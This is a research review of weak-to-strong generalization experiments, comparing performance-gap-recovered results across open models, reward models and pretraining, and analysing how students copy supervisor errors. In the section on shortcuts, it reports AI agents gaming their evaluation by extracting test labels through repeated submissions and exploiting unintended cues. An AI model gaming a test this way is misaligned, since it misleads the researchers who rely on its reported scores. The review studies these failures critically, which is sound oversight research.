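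Unlike in the original binary classification task, the models learn to write the answer, and a prediction counts as correct if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. Training lasts five epochs, and the published accuracies are means over three runs. With randomly split training data, those means give the following PGRs.

| Dataset | Supervisor | 410M student | 1B student | 1.4B student | 2.8B student |
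|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 70M | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ARC | 160M | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| ARC | 410M | – | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| QuaRTz | 70M | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| QuaRTz | 160M | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| QuaRTz | 410M | – | −0.75 | −0.36 | −0.17 |

On ARC, PGR fluctuates without a trend as student size increases, but the accuracy gain grows. Under the 70-million-parameter supervisor, the gain rises from 1.9 points for the 410-million-parameter student to 6.3 points for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Larger students recovered about the same share of a larger gap.

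The two smallest supervisors score 24% to 25% on ARC, which is no better than guessing. Their labels contain hardly any information about which answer is right, so the students can't have learned to answer science questions from them. More likely, the larger models could already do a little better than chance, and training on nearly random answers did not destroy that ability. A PGR of 0.6 here therefore probably reflects what the students could already do, not successful supervision.

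The same two supervisors also perform at chance on QuaRTz, scoring 49% to 51%. Their students score 50% to 51%, although the ceiling rises to 73%. Either the students had no usable ability of their own on this task, or the training hid it.

The students in the last row of the table do almost equally badly, scoring 3.1, 3.3 and 2.6 points below their supervisor. PGR still rises steeply, from −0.75 to −0.17, because the gap grows from 4 points to 15, and dividing a nearly constant loss by a larger gap brings PGR closer to zero. This rise resembles the original trend, but a negative PGR can rise simply because the ceiling went up.

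Part of that loss may come from how the data were split. The 410-million supervisor scored 59% on the test set but only about 56% on the examples it labeled for the students, and the students also scored about 56%. Agrawal and colleagues also ran a version in which the supervisor trains on easy questions and the student on hard ones. In that version, the supervisor was slightly more accurate on the examples it labeled (53%) than on the test (51%), and PGR was −0.07, 0.18 and 0.18 for the same three students. This is the closest the Pythia results come to a real rise, but it depends on the first value, where the gap is under 5 points and the student's standard error alone is 0.7. The easy-to-hard version of ARC is uninformative because the ceiling scored below the supervisor in 7 of the 15 pairs.

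Newer models did much better on the same questions. With Qwen2.5-3B as supervisor and Qwen2.5-7B as student, the baseline PGR was 0.51 on ARC, 0.49 on QuaRTz and 0.28 on a set of mathematics questions. However, these students also trained on the correctly labeled half of the data, and Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well when trained on that half alone. Adding the weak labels raised its accuracy by 0.7 points on ARC and 1.5 on QuaRTz, and did not change it on mathematics.

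Agrawal and colleagues also ran OpenAI's code on SciQ, with GPT-2 models and Qwen-1.8B. Qwen-1.8B is about the same size as the largest GPT-2 but has a much higher ceiling, so Agrawal and colleagues conclude that size is a poor measure of model strength. As a student, Qwen-1.8B had a lower PGR than the largest GPT-2, whereas the original trend would suggest that the more capable student recovers a larger share of the gap.

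### Two sweeps with larger students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) shows the clearest rise in PGR with student size. The models classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and the student is trained and tested on reviews by people who did not write any of the supervisor's training data. The supervisor, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 66.3%.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, accuracy rose to 67.7% against a ceiling of 70.8%, for a PGR of 30%. With Qwen2.5-14B, it rose to 71.0% against a ceiling of 75.7%, for a PGR of 50%. The gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling doubled, and the student's gain over the supervisor more than tripled. Unlike in the QuaRTz case, the higher PGR reflects a real improvement in the student.

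In a second comparison from the same paper, Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on Indian medical exam questions and then supervised two sizes of Meditron, a family of medical language models, on American ones. PGR stayed flat, at about 18% for both the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter student. The figure for the smaller student is unreliable because the gap was only 1.9 points and the student gained 0.3 points. The supervisor scored 25.7%, so its labels may have been little better than guesses.

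Unlike the original students, these were linear classifiers trained on top of a frozen pretrained model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* also searched for the best learning rate and training length separately in each experiment. This tuning probably matters more than the freezing, since Burns and colleagues had found similar results with and without freezing.

The paper's repeat of OpenAI's ImageNet experiment with AlexNet and ViT-B/8 suggests how much such choices can matter. The supervisor and ceiling scored 54.9% and 74.5%, close to the original 56.6% and 74.9%. But the student reached 66.8% rather than the original 64.2%, and PGR was 61% rather than 41.5%. The two attempts therefore differ by about as much as the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter students do on Amazon reviews.

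### Results that do not test the classification trend

Two other papers add no evidence about classification, although their experiments resemble classification sweeps. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL, and four of Pythia, up to 1 billion parameters. They tried every weaker-to-stronger pairing within each family, mainly to compare the ordinary loss with a reversed one that favors the supervisor's confident answers. The models chose between two responses to a prompt, so this is reward modeling even though the output is binary.

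Yao and colleagues report that student accuracy rose with student size when the supervisor was fixed, and with supervisor size when the student was fixed. They show accuracies in bar charts but don't report PGR. Larger students usually have higher ceilings, so PGR could rise, stay flat or fall as accuracy rises.

In the other paper, *Explanation, Debate, Align*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024) report the same three patterns as the original study, which would be an impressive replication if the evidence were independent. They describe using GPT-4-family models across the same seven orders of magnitude of compute. They say they accessed the models through OpenAI's API and replaced the output layer, which the public API does not let customers do.

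The paper's description of its data also has gaps. The methods section lists two task families, language classification and chess, but the results include ChatGPT reward modeling. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama don't explain where they got the comparisons for it, and OpenAI's were proprietary. They mention ethics among the language tasks, but none of the 22 datasets they list is about ethics. Several headline figures also match those in the original paper, such as a median PGR of about 25% at the widest gaps. Unless they explain how they obtained the models and the preference data, their paper should not count as a second observation of the three patterns.

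### How much of the original range the open sweeps cover

The table compares the range of student sizes under a single supervisor. The lower compute figure applies if every model in a sweep was trained on the same amount of text, and the higher one applies if the amount of text grew in proportion to parameters.

| Study and task | Students | Range of student compute | PGR as the student grows |
|---|---|---|---|
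| Burns and colleagues, 22 datasets | GPT-4 family | Up to about 10,000,000-fold | Median rises |
| EleutherAI, 21 datasets | Llama 3 8B | One student | Not tested; positive on all 21 |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 3 datasets | Qwen-14B | One student | Not tested; positive on all 3 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, ARC, random split | Pythia 160M to 2.8B | 18- to 310-fold | No steady trend |
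| Agrawal and colleagues, QuaRTz, random split | Pythia 160M to 2.8B | 18- to 310-fold | Near zero or negative |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Amazon reviews | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | 2- to 4-fold | Rises from 30% to 50% |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, medical exams | Meditron 7B and 70B | 10- to 100-fold | Flat at about 18% |

Even on the generous assumption, the Pythia students cover about two and a half of the original seven orders of magnitude. They are also small, old models that barely beat guessing on ARC. The Amazon comparison uses much better models, but they span at most a fourfold range, so it is more like two neighboring points on the original curve than a full curve.

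The number of datasets limits these sweeps just as much. The original rise is in a median over 22 datasets, whereas each open sweep follows one dataset at a time. Results on ARC or medical exams could be flat even if the median rose, and Amazon reviews could show a steep rise even if it didn't. These sweeps therefore neither confirm nor contradict the original trend. The evidence that PGR is usually positive on language classification is much stronger, because it includes 21 datasets, different model families and code written outside OpenAI.

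A related pretraining experiment suggests that the choice of measure would still matter in a wider sweep. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varies the sizes of the teacher and the student, which learns general language modeling from the teacher's predictions. Every smaller teacher made the 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data, but learning from smaller teachers helped students predict unfamiliar text and do better on downstream tasks.

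## Later tests on preferences and text generation

Burns and colleagues measured a PGR of about 10% on reward modeling, using proprietary data and a single training recipe. This result could reflect something about human preferences or only about that setup. Later experiments with open data and newer models favor the second explanation, because some students recovered nearly the whole gap on preferences, although others did worse than their supervisors.

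### Reward models on six open datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on six public preference datasets. Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback compare responses on helpfulness, while Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL compare them on harmlessness. The Anthropic labels come from people who picked the better response, the HelpSteer3 labels from several annotators who graded each comparison, and the UltraFeedback labels from GPT-4's ratings of the responses.

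Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct supervised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B. As in the original experiment, each model scored one response at a time, and the student trained on the supervisor's soft labels. Training lasted three epochs instead of one and used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. The table gives the results of naive finetuning on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, in percentage points of accuracy.

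| Dataset | Llama gap | Llama gain | Llama PGR | Qwen gap | Qwen gain | Qwen PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 32% | 3.5 | −3.1 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.2 | 3.1 | 99% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 2.4 | 1.7 | 73% | 0.5 | −0.4 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.5 | 3.1 | 123% | 0.9 | 1.5 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.4 | 4.9 | 146% | 0.1 | 0.8 | over 1,000% |
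| RAIL | 1.9 | 1.0 | 56% | 2.7 | −0.5 | −19% |

The Llama student beat its supervisor on all six datasets. In total, it recovered 15.6 points of an 18.6-point performance gap, or 84%. If the true PGR were 10% on each dataset, it would have gained about 2 points in total.

The individual percentages are much less certain than the total. PKU-SafeRLHF has 1,222 test comparisons, so sampling error in the student's accuracy is about 0.8 points, or a quarter of the gap. The two Llama results above 100% therefore don't show that weak labels are better than true ones. About 40% of the standard deviations that Le and colleagues report across three training runs are exactly 0.72 or 0.77. This is odd for independent measurements, and they don't explain it, so test-set size is a safer guide to the error.

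Most of the Qwen percentages are meaningless because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is so small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it is 0.08 points, which is about one test comparison. Only HelpSteer3 and RAIL have Qwen gaps above one point, and the student did worse than its supervisor on both.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's success may be partly due to its earlier instruction tuning, which included training on human preferences. Le and colleagues don't report how well it could judge the comparisons before it saw any weak labels, so how much the labels added is unknown. But Qwen3-8B had also been trained to follow instructions, and it did badly where there was a measurable gap, so previous training doesn't guarantee a high PGR.

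The training recipe matters here too. On HelpSteer3, early stopping raised the Llama student's gain from 1.7 to 2.5 points, for a PGR of 47%, but made the Qwen student's loss slightly larger. Le and colleagues' method, which penalizes the student when its internal activations move away from those of the pretrained model, raised PGR to 67% for Llama and 9% for Qwen. The dataset and the two model pairs were the same throughout, so neither the task nor the capability gap can explain the differences between methods.

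### Reward models on unfamiliar comparisons

Le and colleagues mainly asked whether a student's gains carry over to other preference data. They trained each supervisor and student on one dataset and tested them, without further training, on the other two in the same category. This gives 12 tests per model family.

They report accuracy gains for these tests but not PGR, which can be calculated from their published accuracies. The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on true labels from the *source* dataset. The table averages the gaps and gains, then divides the average gain by the average gap so that tiny gaps don't dominate.

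| Models and test data | Average gap | Average gain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same dataset | 3.1 points | 2.6 points | 84% |
| Llama, other datasets | 4.3 points | 2.8 points | 65% |
| Qwen, same dataset | 1.3 points | −0.2 points | −16% |
| Qwen, other datasets | 2.8 points | 2.1 points | 73% |

On unfamiliar data, Llama recovered a smaller share of the performance gap (PGR), even though its accuracy gain rose slightly, because the gap grew proportionally more. This also happened in the ImageNet experiment, but here the test data changed and the models stayed the same. PGR varies widely between individual tests, from 0% to 152% for Llama, and two Qwen tests have no usable PGR because the ceiling didn't beat the supervisor.

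In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests, tied once and lost once by 0.04 points. The failure in the title is a drop in accuracy, which can be severe even when the student stays ahead of its supervisor. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing gives 50%. Its supervisor scored 53.0% there, and even the ceiling model scored only 61.0%.

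Le and colleagues separate the two causes of this drop. On unfamiliar data, naive students scored on average 6.4 points below a large model trained on true labels from the test dataset. The change of dataset accounts for 5.2 of those points, because models trained on true source labels lose that much too. The other 1.2 points come from using weak labels, which lower scores by a similar amount, 1.0 points, on familiar data. Most of the drop is therefore a general problem with reward models that would remain even with perfect supervision.

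In a small test of reward models in use, which the original study lacked, Llama reward models chose the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The naive student trained on UltraFeedback picked the top response 53.6% of the time, and the one trained on HelpSteer3 picked it 45.2% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Without scores for the supervisor and the ceiling, the test doesn't show whether a higher PGR leads to better choices.

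### From 0.23 to 0.97 with the same two models

Wen and colleagues studied chat preferences with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and a 4-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-4B-Base. The student was a base model, so it had not had the instruction tuning that complicates the Llama results. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined held-out comparisons from those datasets with unfamiliar ones from two reward-model benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

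Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods:

- training on the weak labels;
- training only on the labels about which the supervisor was confident;
- drawing out the student's own judgments, starting from its zero-shot answers;
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then raised it to 0.97 over five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

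Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student for two epochs on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, then for three epochs on all the examples at half the learning rate. This reached 0.68. The method used the same supervisor and weak labels as naive finetuning, and mainly changed the order in which the student saw the labels.

A method that reached 0.93 relied much more on the student. It searched the student's activations for a direction that gave opposite readings when the two responses swapped places, because a judgment of which response is better should reverse when they swap. The search used no labels, so it didn't show which end of the direction meant "better", and the agents chose the end that agreed with most of the weak labels. They then gave more weight to examples on which the student's activations and the supervisor agreed, and trained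 the student on the resulting sample. Finally, they adjusted the student, without using labels, to give confident answers that stayed consistent when the responses swapped places.

The weak supervisor contributes much less in that method than in naive finetuning. The student's PGR of 0.93 mostly reflects how well the agents could draw out what the student already represented, so it isn't directly comparable to the original 10%, because the method changed as well as the data. The researchers' 0.23 is a fairer comparison with the 10% and is also low, although it comes from the best of four tuned methods, not from naive finetuning alone.

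### Shortcuts and selection in the agents' scores

Some agents used their unlimited scoring attempts to extract the test labels. An agent changed its answer to one test question, kept the others the same and checked whether PGR went up. If it did, the new answer was correct. The agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about.

Agents found other shortcuts on two further tasks, which asked whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem was correct. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and chose that answer. On programming, agents ran the code against tests, or worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models tended to be correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was as strict as around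 ten over hundreds of hours.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment for general readers, the team disqualified the entries in which it detected hacks like these. Disqualifying them doesn't remove the inflation that comes from choosing the best of many attempts that didn't hack the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect served as a validation set. The best method's true PGR is probably below 0.97, though nobody has measured by how much.

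Selection is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the best method also worked on tasks the agents hadn't used to develop it. After some retuning of its settings, it reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best method, which relied on the student's zero-shot predictions, reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming, where those predictions were much weaker.

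A test on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to it, using data on which chat responses people found more helpful, and accuracy improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had reached 0.78, so the strongest methods remain untested at that scale.

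The method uses the supervisor's confidence and the student's own leaning to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then trains the student on the corrected probabilities. Sonnet 4's base model leaned only slightly toward either answer when it had to respond with a single letter, A or B, which left little to correct the labels with. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of posing the question would help. They don't give a PGR for this test, so it's unclear how much room for improvement there was.

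With the same supervisor, student and comparisons, PGR was 0.23 under one set of methods and far higher under another, so low recovery isn't inherent to preference data. The experiment doesn't show how PGR changes with the capability gap, because it used only one supervisor and one student, whose parameter counts differ by a factor of eight. The agents' best method might work as well with a student 800 times larger than its supervisor, or it might fail completely. The Sonnet 4 result doesn't resolve this either, because the data and the way of reading the model's preferences changed along with the model.

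### Students trained on generated text

In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, each weak label is an entire response that the supervisor writes to a prompt, and the student learns to write similar responses. The score is a win rate, the share of prompts on which a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's response to one written by GPT-4. The figures below average four win rates, some adjusted for response length or style, from the AlpacaEval2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

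Plain finetuning lowered the students' win rates. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 35% to 23% after training on responses from Qwen2.5-3B, leaving it about level with the smaller model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student fell from 26% to 14%, well below the 22% of its 3-billion-parameter supervisor.

A better supervisor prevented the damage but didn't produce a weak-to-strong gain. Preference training raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate to 38%. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on that model's new responses reached 36%, slightly above the student's starting point but below the supervisor's win rate.

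The paper's own method instead generates training responses by favoring words whose probability rose when the supervisor went through preference training, which should strengthen whatever the supervisor learned about good responses. The student first imitates these responses and then trains to prefer them to its own. The Qwen student reached 53%, about 15 points above its preference-trained supervisor. PGR can't be calculated because the experiment has no ceiling, which would be a 7-billion-parameter model trained directly on the original preference signal.

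The paper concludes from tests of this method that smaller capability gaps lead to larger improvements, measured from the student's own starting point rather than by its lead over the supervisor. However, the comparisons behind this conclusion also vary factors other than the gap.

| Pairs compared (supervisor → student) | Supervisor | Student | Size ratios | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
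| 7B → 7B and 1.5B → 7B | Changes | Same | 1 and 4.7 | 7B → 7B |
| 3B → 7B and 1.5B → 3B | Changes | Changes | 2.3 and 2 | 3B → 7B |
| 1.5B → 3B and 1.5B → 7B | Same | Changes | 2 and 4.7 | Not discussed |

The 7-billion-parameter supervisor is closer to the student, but it also writes better responses, and students might learn more from better responses whatever the gap between the models. The second comparison fits that explanation, since the pair with the stronger supervisor improved more despite a slightly larger size ratio. That pair also had the larger student, so the comparison doesn't prove anything on its own. The third comparison would keep the supervisor's responses the same and show whether a larger student learns more or less from them. The experiments include both pairs, but the paper doesn't discuss how they compare.

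### Weak teachers in pretraining

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* moves the question to pretraining, where the student starts from random weights. Language models ordinarily learn by predicting the next token of real text. In this study, the student also learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. The training loss combines the two:

loss = (1 − α) × error on the real next token + α × distance from the teacher's probabilities

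The value of α ranges from 0, which is ordinary pretraining, to 1, which is training on the teacher alone. For an 8-billion-parameter student with smaller teachers, the best α was usually 0.2, which gave the real text 80% of the weight. By contrast, the student in weak-to-strong experiments sees no true labels.

The study also uses a different baseline. It compares each student with the same model after ordinary pretraining, which uses only true labels. This baseline is the ceiling in weak-to-strong terms, so any improvement over it corresponds to a PGR above 1.

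The table gives changes from that baseline in perplexity on text like the training data and in average accuracy on 15 downstream tasks, such as science questions and reading comprehension. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and its sign is set so that a positive change is an improvement. All teachers and students trained on 50 billion tokens.

| Teacher | 1.7B student | 3.8B student | 8B student |
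|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | −0.3% / +0.7% | −1.8% / +0.3% | −3.2% / −0.3% |
| 1.7B | – | −0.3% / +0.1% | −1.9% / +0.6% |
| 3.8B | – | – | −0.6% / +1.8% |

All three teachers smaller than the 8-billion-parameter student made it worse at predicting text similar to the training data, but improved its performance on text unlike that data by 1.4% to 4.8%. The two largest of these teachers also improved its downstream accuracy, while the smallest lowered it slightly.

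The downstream changes are small. They are relative, so the 1.8% improvement on a baseline accuracy of 43.5% is less than one percentage point. The researchers also tried six values of α and kept the best one for each type of test, which favors positive results. But they tried no value between 0 and 0.2, and a lighter use of the weak teacher might have avoided some of the harm on familiar text.

Training on the teacher alone is much closer to naive finetuning, and the benefit disappeared under this setup. In the study, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way with the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher saw its perplexity on familiar text rise by 21.8%, from 12.2 to about 14.9, which matched the teacher's. PGR, calculated from perplexity, was therefore close to zero. The larger model had the capacity to do better, but it had no earlier pretraining and no real next tokens to correct the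 teacher's errors.

This is the only one of these experiments to report how results change with the capability gap when the teacher stays the same, as it does within each row of the table. In both rows with more than one student, the effect on familiar text gets steadily worse as the student gets larger. Downstream accuracy falls in the first row and rises slightly in the second.

No similar study exists yet for preferences with open models. Both Le and colleagues and Wen and colleagues paired each supervisor with a single student. Yao and colleagues varied the student but reported accuracy rather than PGR. None of these studies can therefore show whether Burns and colleagues' finding, that PGR stayed roughly constant as reward models grew, holds outside OpenAI.

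## How students copy or reject the supervisor's errors

A student trained only on weak labels beats its supervisor if it corrects more of the supervisor's errors than it adds of its own. PGR measures only the net result, so a student with a PGR near zero may have copied almost every label, or it may have corrected many errors and added about as many new ones.

### Student accuracy and agreement

Student–supervisor agreement is the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. Splitting it by whether the supervisor is right leads to a formula for the student's accuracy. The formula is this report's own arithmetic and uses four quantities:

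- *w* is the supervisor's accuracy.
- *a* is how often the student agrees when the supervisor is right.
- *b* is how often the student agrees when the supervisor is wrong.
- *q* is how often the student is right when it departs from a wrong answer.

Where the supervisor is right, the student is right only if it agrees, which contributes *wa*. Where the supervisor is wrong, the student has to disagree and also find the right answer. Adding the two cases:

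student accuracy = *wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*)*q*

On a yes-or-no question or a choice between two responses, *q* is 1, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. A chess position usually has many legal moves, so a student can reject one wrong move and play another wrong one.

Suppose a supervisor labels 60% of questions correctly, and its student agrees with 90% of the correct labels and 70% of the wrong ones. The student's accuracy is then 0.54 + 0.12*q*, where *q* is the fraction of rejected wrong labels for which the student gives the correct answer. If each question has only two possible answers, *q* is 1 and the student's accuracy is 66%, six points above the supervisor's. If *q* is 0.3, it is 57.6%, which is 2.4 points below. The student agrees with its supervisor on 82% of questions in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how often it gives the correct answer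 after rejecting a wrong label.

This could explain the poor results on chess, but the example makes that explanation look stronger than it is because it gives both supervisors 60% accuracy. The student outperforms its supervisor when *q* is greater than *w*(1 − *a*) / ((1 − *w*)(1 − *b*)), which is 0.5 in this example. For a chess supervisor that solves only 20% of the puzzles, with the same *a* and *b*, the threshold is about 0.08, because there are many more errors to correct and fewer right answers to lose. A student with a *q* of 0.3 would score 25.2%, about five percentage points above that supervisor.

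A low *q* also doesn't explain why PGR fell as chess students grew. Larger models play better chess, so *q* should rise with student size. For PGR to fall, the larger students would have to get more of the supervisor's correct moves wrong, or make too few additional corrections to keep up with the rising ceiling.

### Larger students agree less with their supervisors

Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement on all three task families. With naive finetuning, agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, so agreement above that level means the student has copied some errors.

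Naive students probably copied more than half of their supervisors' errors in most settings. On a yes-or-no task, the student's accuracy minus its agreement with the supervisor is (1 − *w*)(1 − 2*b*), where *w* is the supervisor's accuracy and *b* is the share of its errors that the student copies. Agreement is therefore lower than accuracy only if the student copies fewer than half of the errors. Burns and colleagues mention agreement falling below accuracy in only a handful of settings, all with the confidence loss.

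Larger students agreed less with the supervisor, which surprised the researchers because a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels and the training loss rewarded it for doing so. They add that early stopping does not explain the decline, because these students did not use it, unlike those in the main classification runs. On classification, the decline was especially strong on questions that the supervisor got wrong. It also appeared in the cross-entropy loss, which accounts for the models' probabilities as well as their final answers.

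Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited finetuning data. They point to similar findings in knowledge distillation, where a model trained on another model's outputs often fails to match them even when it has enough capacity to do so.

| | Overall agreement as the student grows | Agreement on the supervisor's errors | PGR as the student grows |
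|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Falls | Falls, especially strongly | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Falls | Not reported | Falls |
| Reward modeling | Falls | Falls | Roughly constant |

Agreement with the supervisor fell in all three families, but PGR changed differently in each, so falling agreement alone can't explain the differences between tasks. PGR also depends on which of the supervisor's labels the student stops agreeing with.

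With two possible answers, the student's accuracy gain is the number of errors it corrects minus the number of correct answers it loses, both as a share of all questions:

accuracy gain = (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*) − *w*(1 − *a*)

On classification, larger students evidently corrected many more errors than they lost correct answers. On reward modeling, the balance was much closer to even. Two invented students show how a small gain can arise there, each with a supervisor that is 65% accurate:

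| | Agrees when the supervisor is right | Agrees when the supervisor is wrong | Overall agreement | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student that copies | 99% | 95% | 97.6% | 1.75 points | 0.65 points | 1.1 points |
| Student that departs often | 85.4% | 70% | 80.0% | 10.5 points | 9.5 points | 1.0 point |

PGR would be almost the same for both students, but the one that copies the supervisor's errors has to rely less on the labels. The other already departs from the labels often enough, and has to get better at doing so when they are wrong.

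The falling agreement suggests that OpenAI's larger reward models moved toward the second kind of behavior. Their gains were only about one point. If agreement fell by several points while the gain hardly changed, the student must have contradicted the test labels in nearly half of the extra disagreements. Some of those labels are wrong, which understates how often the student is right when it disagrees with the supervisor. Suppose the two disagree on 10% of comparisons, and the test labels match the student on 5.5% and the supervisor on 4.5%. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the student is actually right on 6% and the supervisor on 4%.

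For chess, Burns and colleagues published only overall agreement, so *a*, *b* and *q* are unknown. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy stayed flat as agreement fell. On a yes-or-no task, this would mean that the extra corrections and the extra lost answers canceled out. In chess, larger students may also have replaced the supervisor's wrong moves with different wrong moves, which lowers agreement without changing accuracy. The individual moves behind the agreement figure would be enough to calculate *a*, *b* and *q* for each student size and test this explanation.

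### Overfitting within one epoch

Models usually overfit by memorizing examples they see many times. OpenAI's reward models saw each comparison only once, yet the performance of those far ahead of their supervisors began to decline well before the end of that single pass. These models had learned to predict the supervisor's labels, including some of the wrong ones, on comparisons they had never seen, so they had not simply memorized the examples.

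On classification, stopping at the best true accuracy gave a PGR 10 points higher than stopping on weak labels across all pairs of models combined, and 15 points higher for pairs with large gaps in compute. Copying errors therefore seems to reduce PGR more when the gap is wide.

On reward modeling, luck may account for part of the 5-point improvement in PGR over the end of training. The accuracy gap is at most 12 points, so the improvement is at most 0.6 points of accuracy, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that noise may inflate their best accuracies slightly. Even if the whole improvement is real, it would leave the typical reward model with a PGR of about 15%, so overfitting late in training can't be the main reason for the low result.

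The largest students overfitted most but agreed least with their supervisors' errors. These findings are compatible because agreement compares students of different sizes, while overfitting compares one student with itself at an earlier step. For example, a large student might copy 45% of the errors at its best point and 60% at the end of training, while a small one copies 75% throughout. The large student also has more ability beyond its supervisor's that the weak labels can override, whereas a student close to its supervisor's size has little.

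### Labels with the same accuracy but different errors

These measurements can't show whether copying causes low PGR, because student size, supervisor size and the supervisor's errors all vary together. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues changed the errors directly while keeping label accuracy the same.

They began with errors that the student could reproduce exactly. They ran science questions from the SciQ dataset through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal features, the numbers that represent each question inside the model. They then trained two linear classifiers on these features, a supervisor and a student. The supervisor used only some of the features. The student used the same ones plus others, so it could always match the supervisor by ignoring the extra features. The supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000 for the student.

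The student hardly improved on its supervisor, although its additional features made improvement possible. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, a sign that it copied the supervisor's errors. It still disagreed sometimes, probably because it had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

Next, they flipped some of the true labels at random until the labels were as accurate as the supervisor's. This time the student ended up far more accurate than its labels, because it couldn't predict which ones were wrong. If 60% of the labels on a yes-or-no task are right and the errors are random, the true answer is still the best guess for every label, since it matches 60% of the time and the wrong answer only 40%. With enough data, learning to predict the labels therefore amounts to learning the task.

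If a supervisor's errors are randomly flipped labels, no student can be expected to match its labels on new questions more often than those labels are right. In the main experiments, students' agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the errors of real weak models must be at least partly predictable.

In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor whose errors the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the predictable ones.

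Burns and colleagues tried to improve weak-to-strong training by adding random noise to real weak labels. The students became worse at reproducing the labels, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. This may be because random noise makes labels harder to match without removing the errors that a student can learn.

Burns and colleagues then repeated the idea with full finetuning on several datasets. They compared real weak labels with five artificial sets, each made by flipping true labels until they were as accurate as the weak supervisor. They flipped labels:

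- at random;
- on the longest prompts;
- on the shortest prompts;
- on the questions about which the strong ceiling was least confident;
- on the questions that the strong ceiling answered correctly with the most confidence.

PGR varied widely between these sets, although every set had the same share of wrong labels. With real weak labels, students often improved for a while before they began to overfit to the errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, they overfit much sooner, because prompt length is an easy pattern to learn. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

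In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, with wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then fit the weak labels perfectly by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, with a reported uncertainty of 0.003.

This is a limiting case, not a forecast, because human supervisors would not write their answers into the question. Together with the experiment on SciQ features, though, it is good evidence that predictable errors lower PGR by themselves. A strong student that knows enough to do better may still copy its supervisor when copying is the easiest way to fit the labels.

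### Longer training on weak labels

Training for longer also increases copying. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained students for longer on preference data about harmless responses in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a separate paper from their comparison of training losses. The smallest GPT-2 model supervised GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL, and the 70-million-parameter Pythia model supervised students of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Training the supervisor, training the student and testing each used a separate set of 4,000 comparisons.

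The main experiments used one epoch to avoid overfitting. When Yao and colleagues increased the number of epochs, the students' accuracy fell toward that of their supervisors in both model families.

The students' calibration error, which is the difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right, also fell toward that of their supervisors. Overfitting usually makes a model more overconfident, so a student whose accuracy falls while its calibration improves is probably becoming more like its supervisor rather than just deteriorating.

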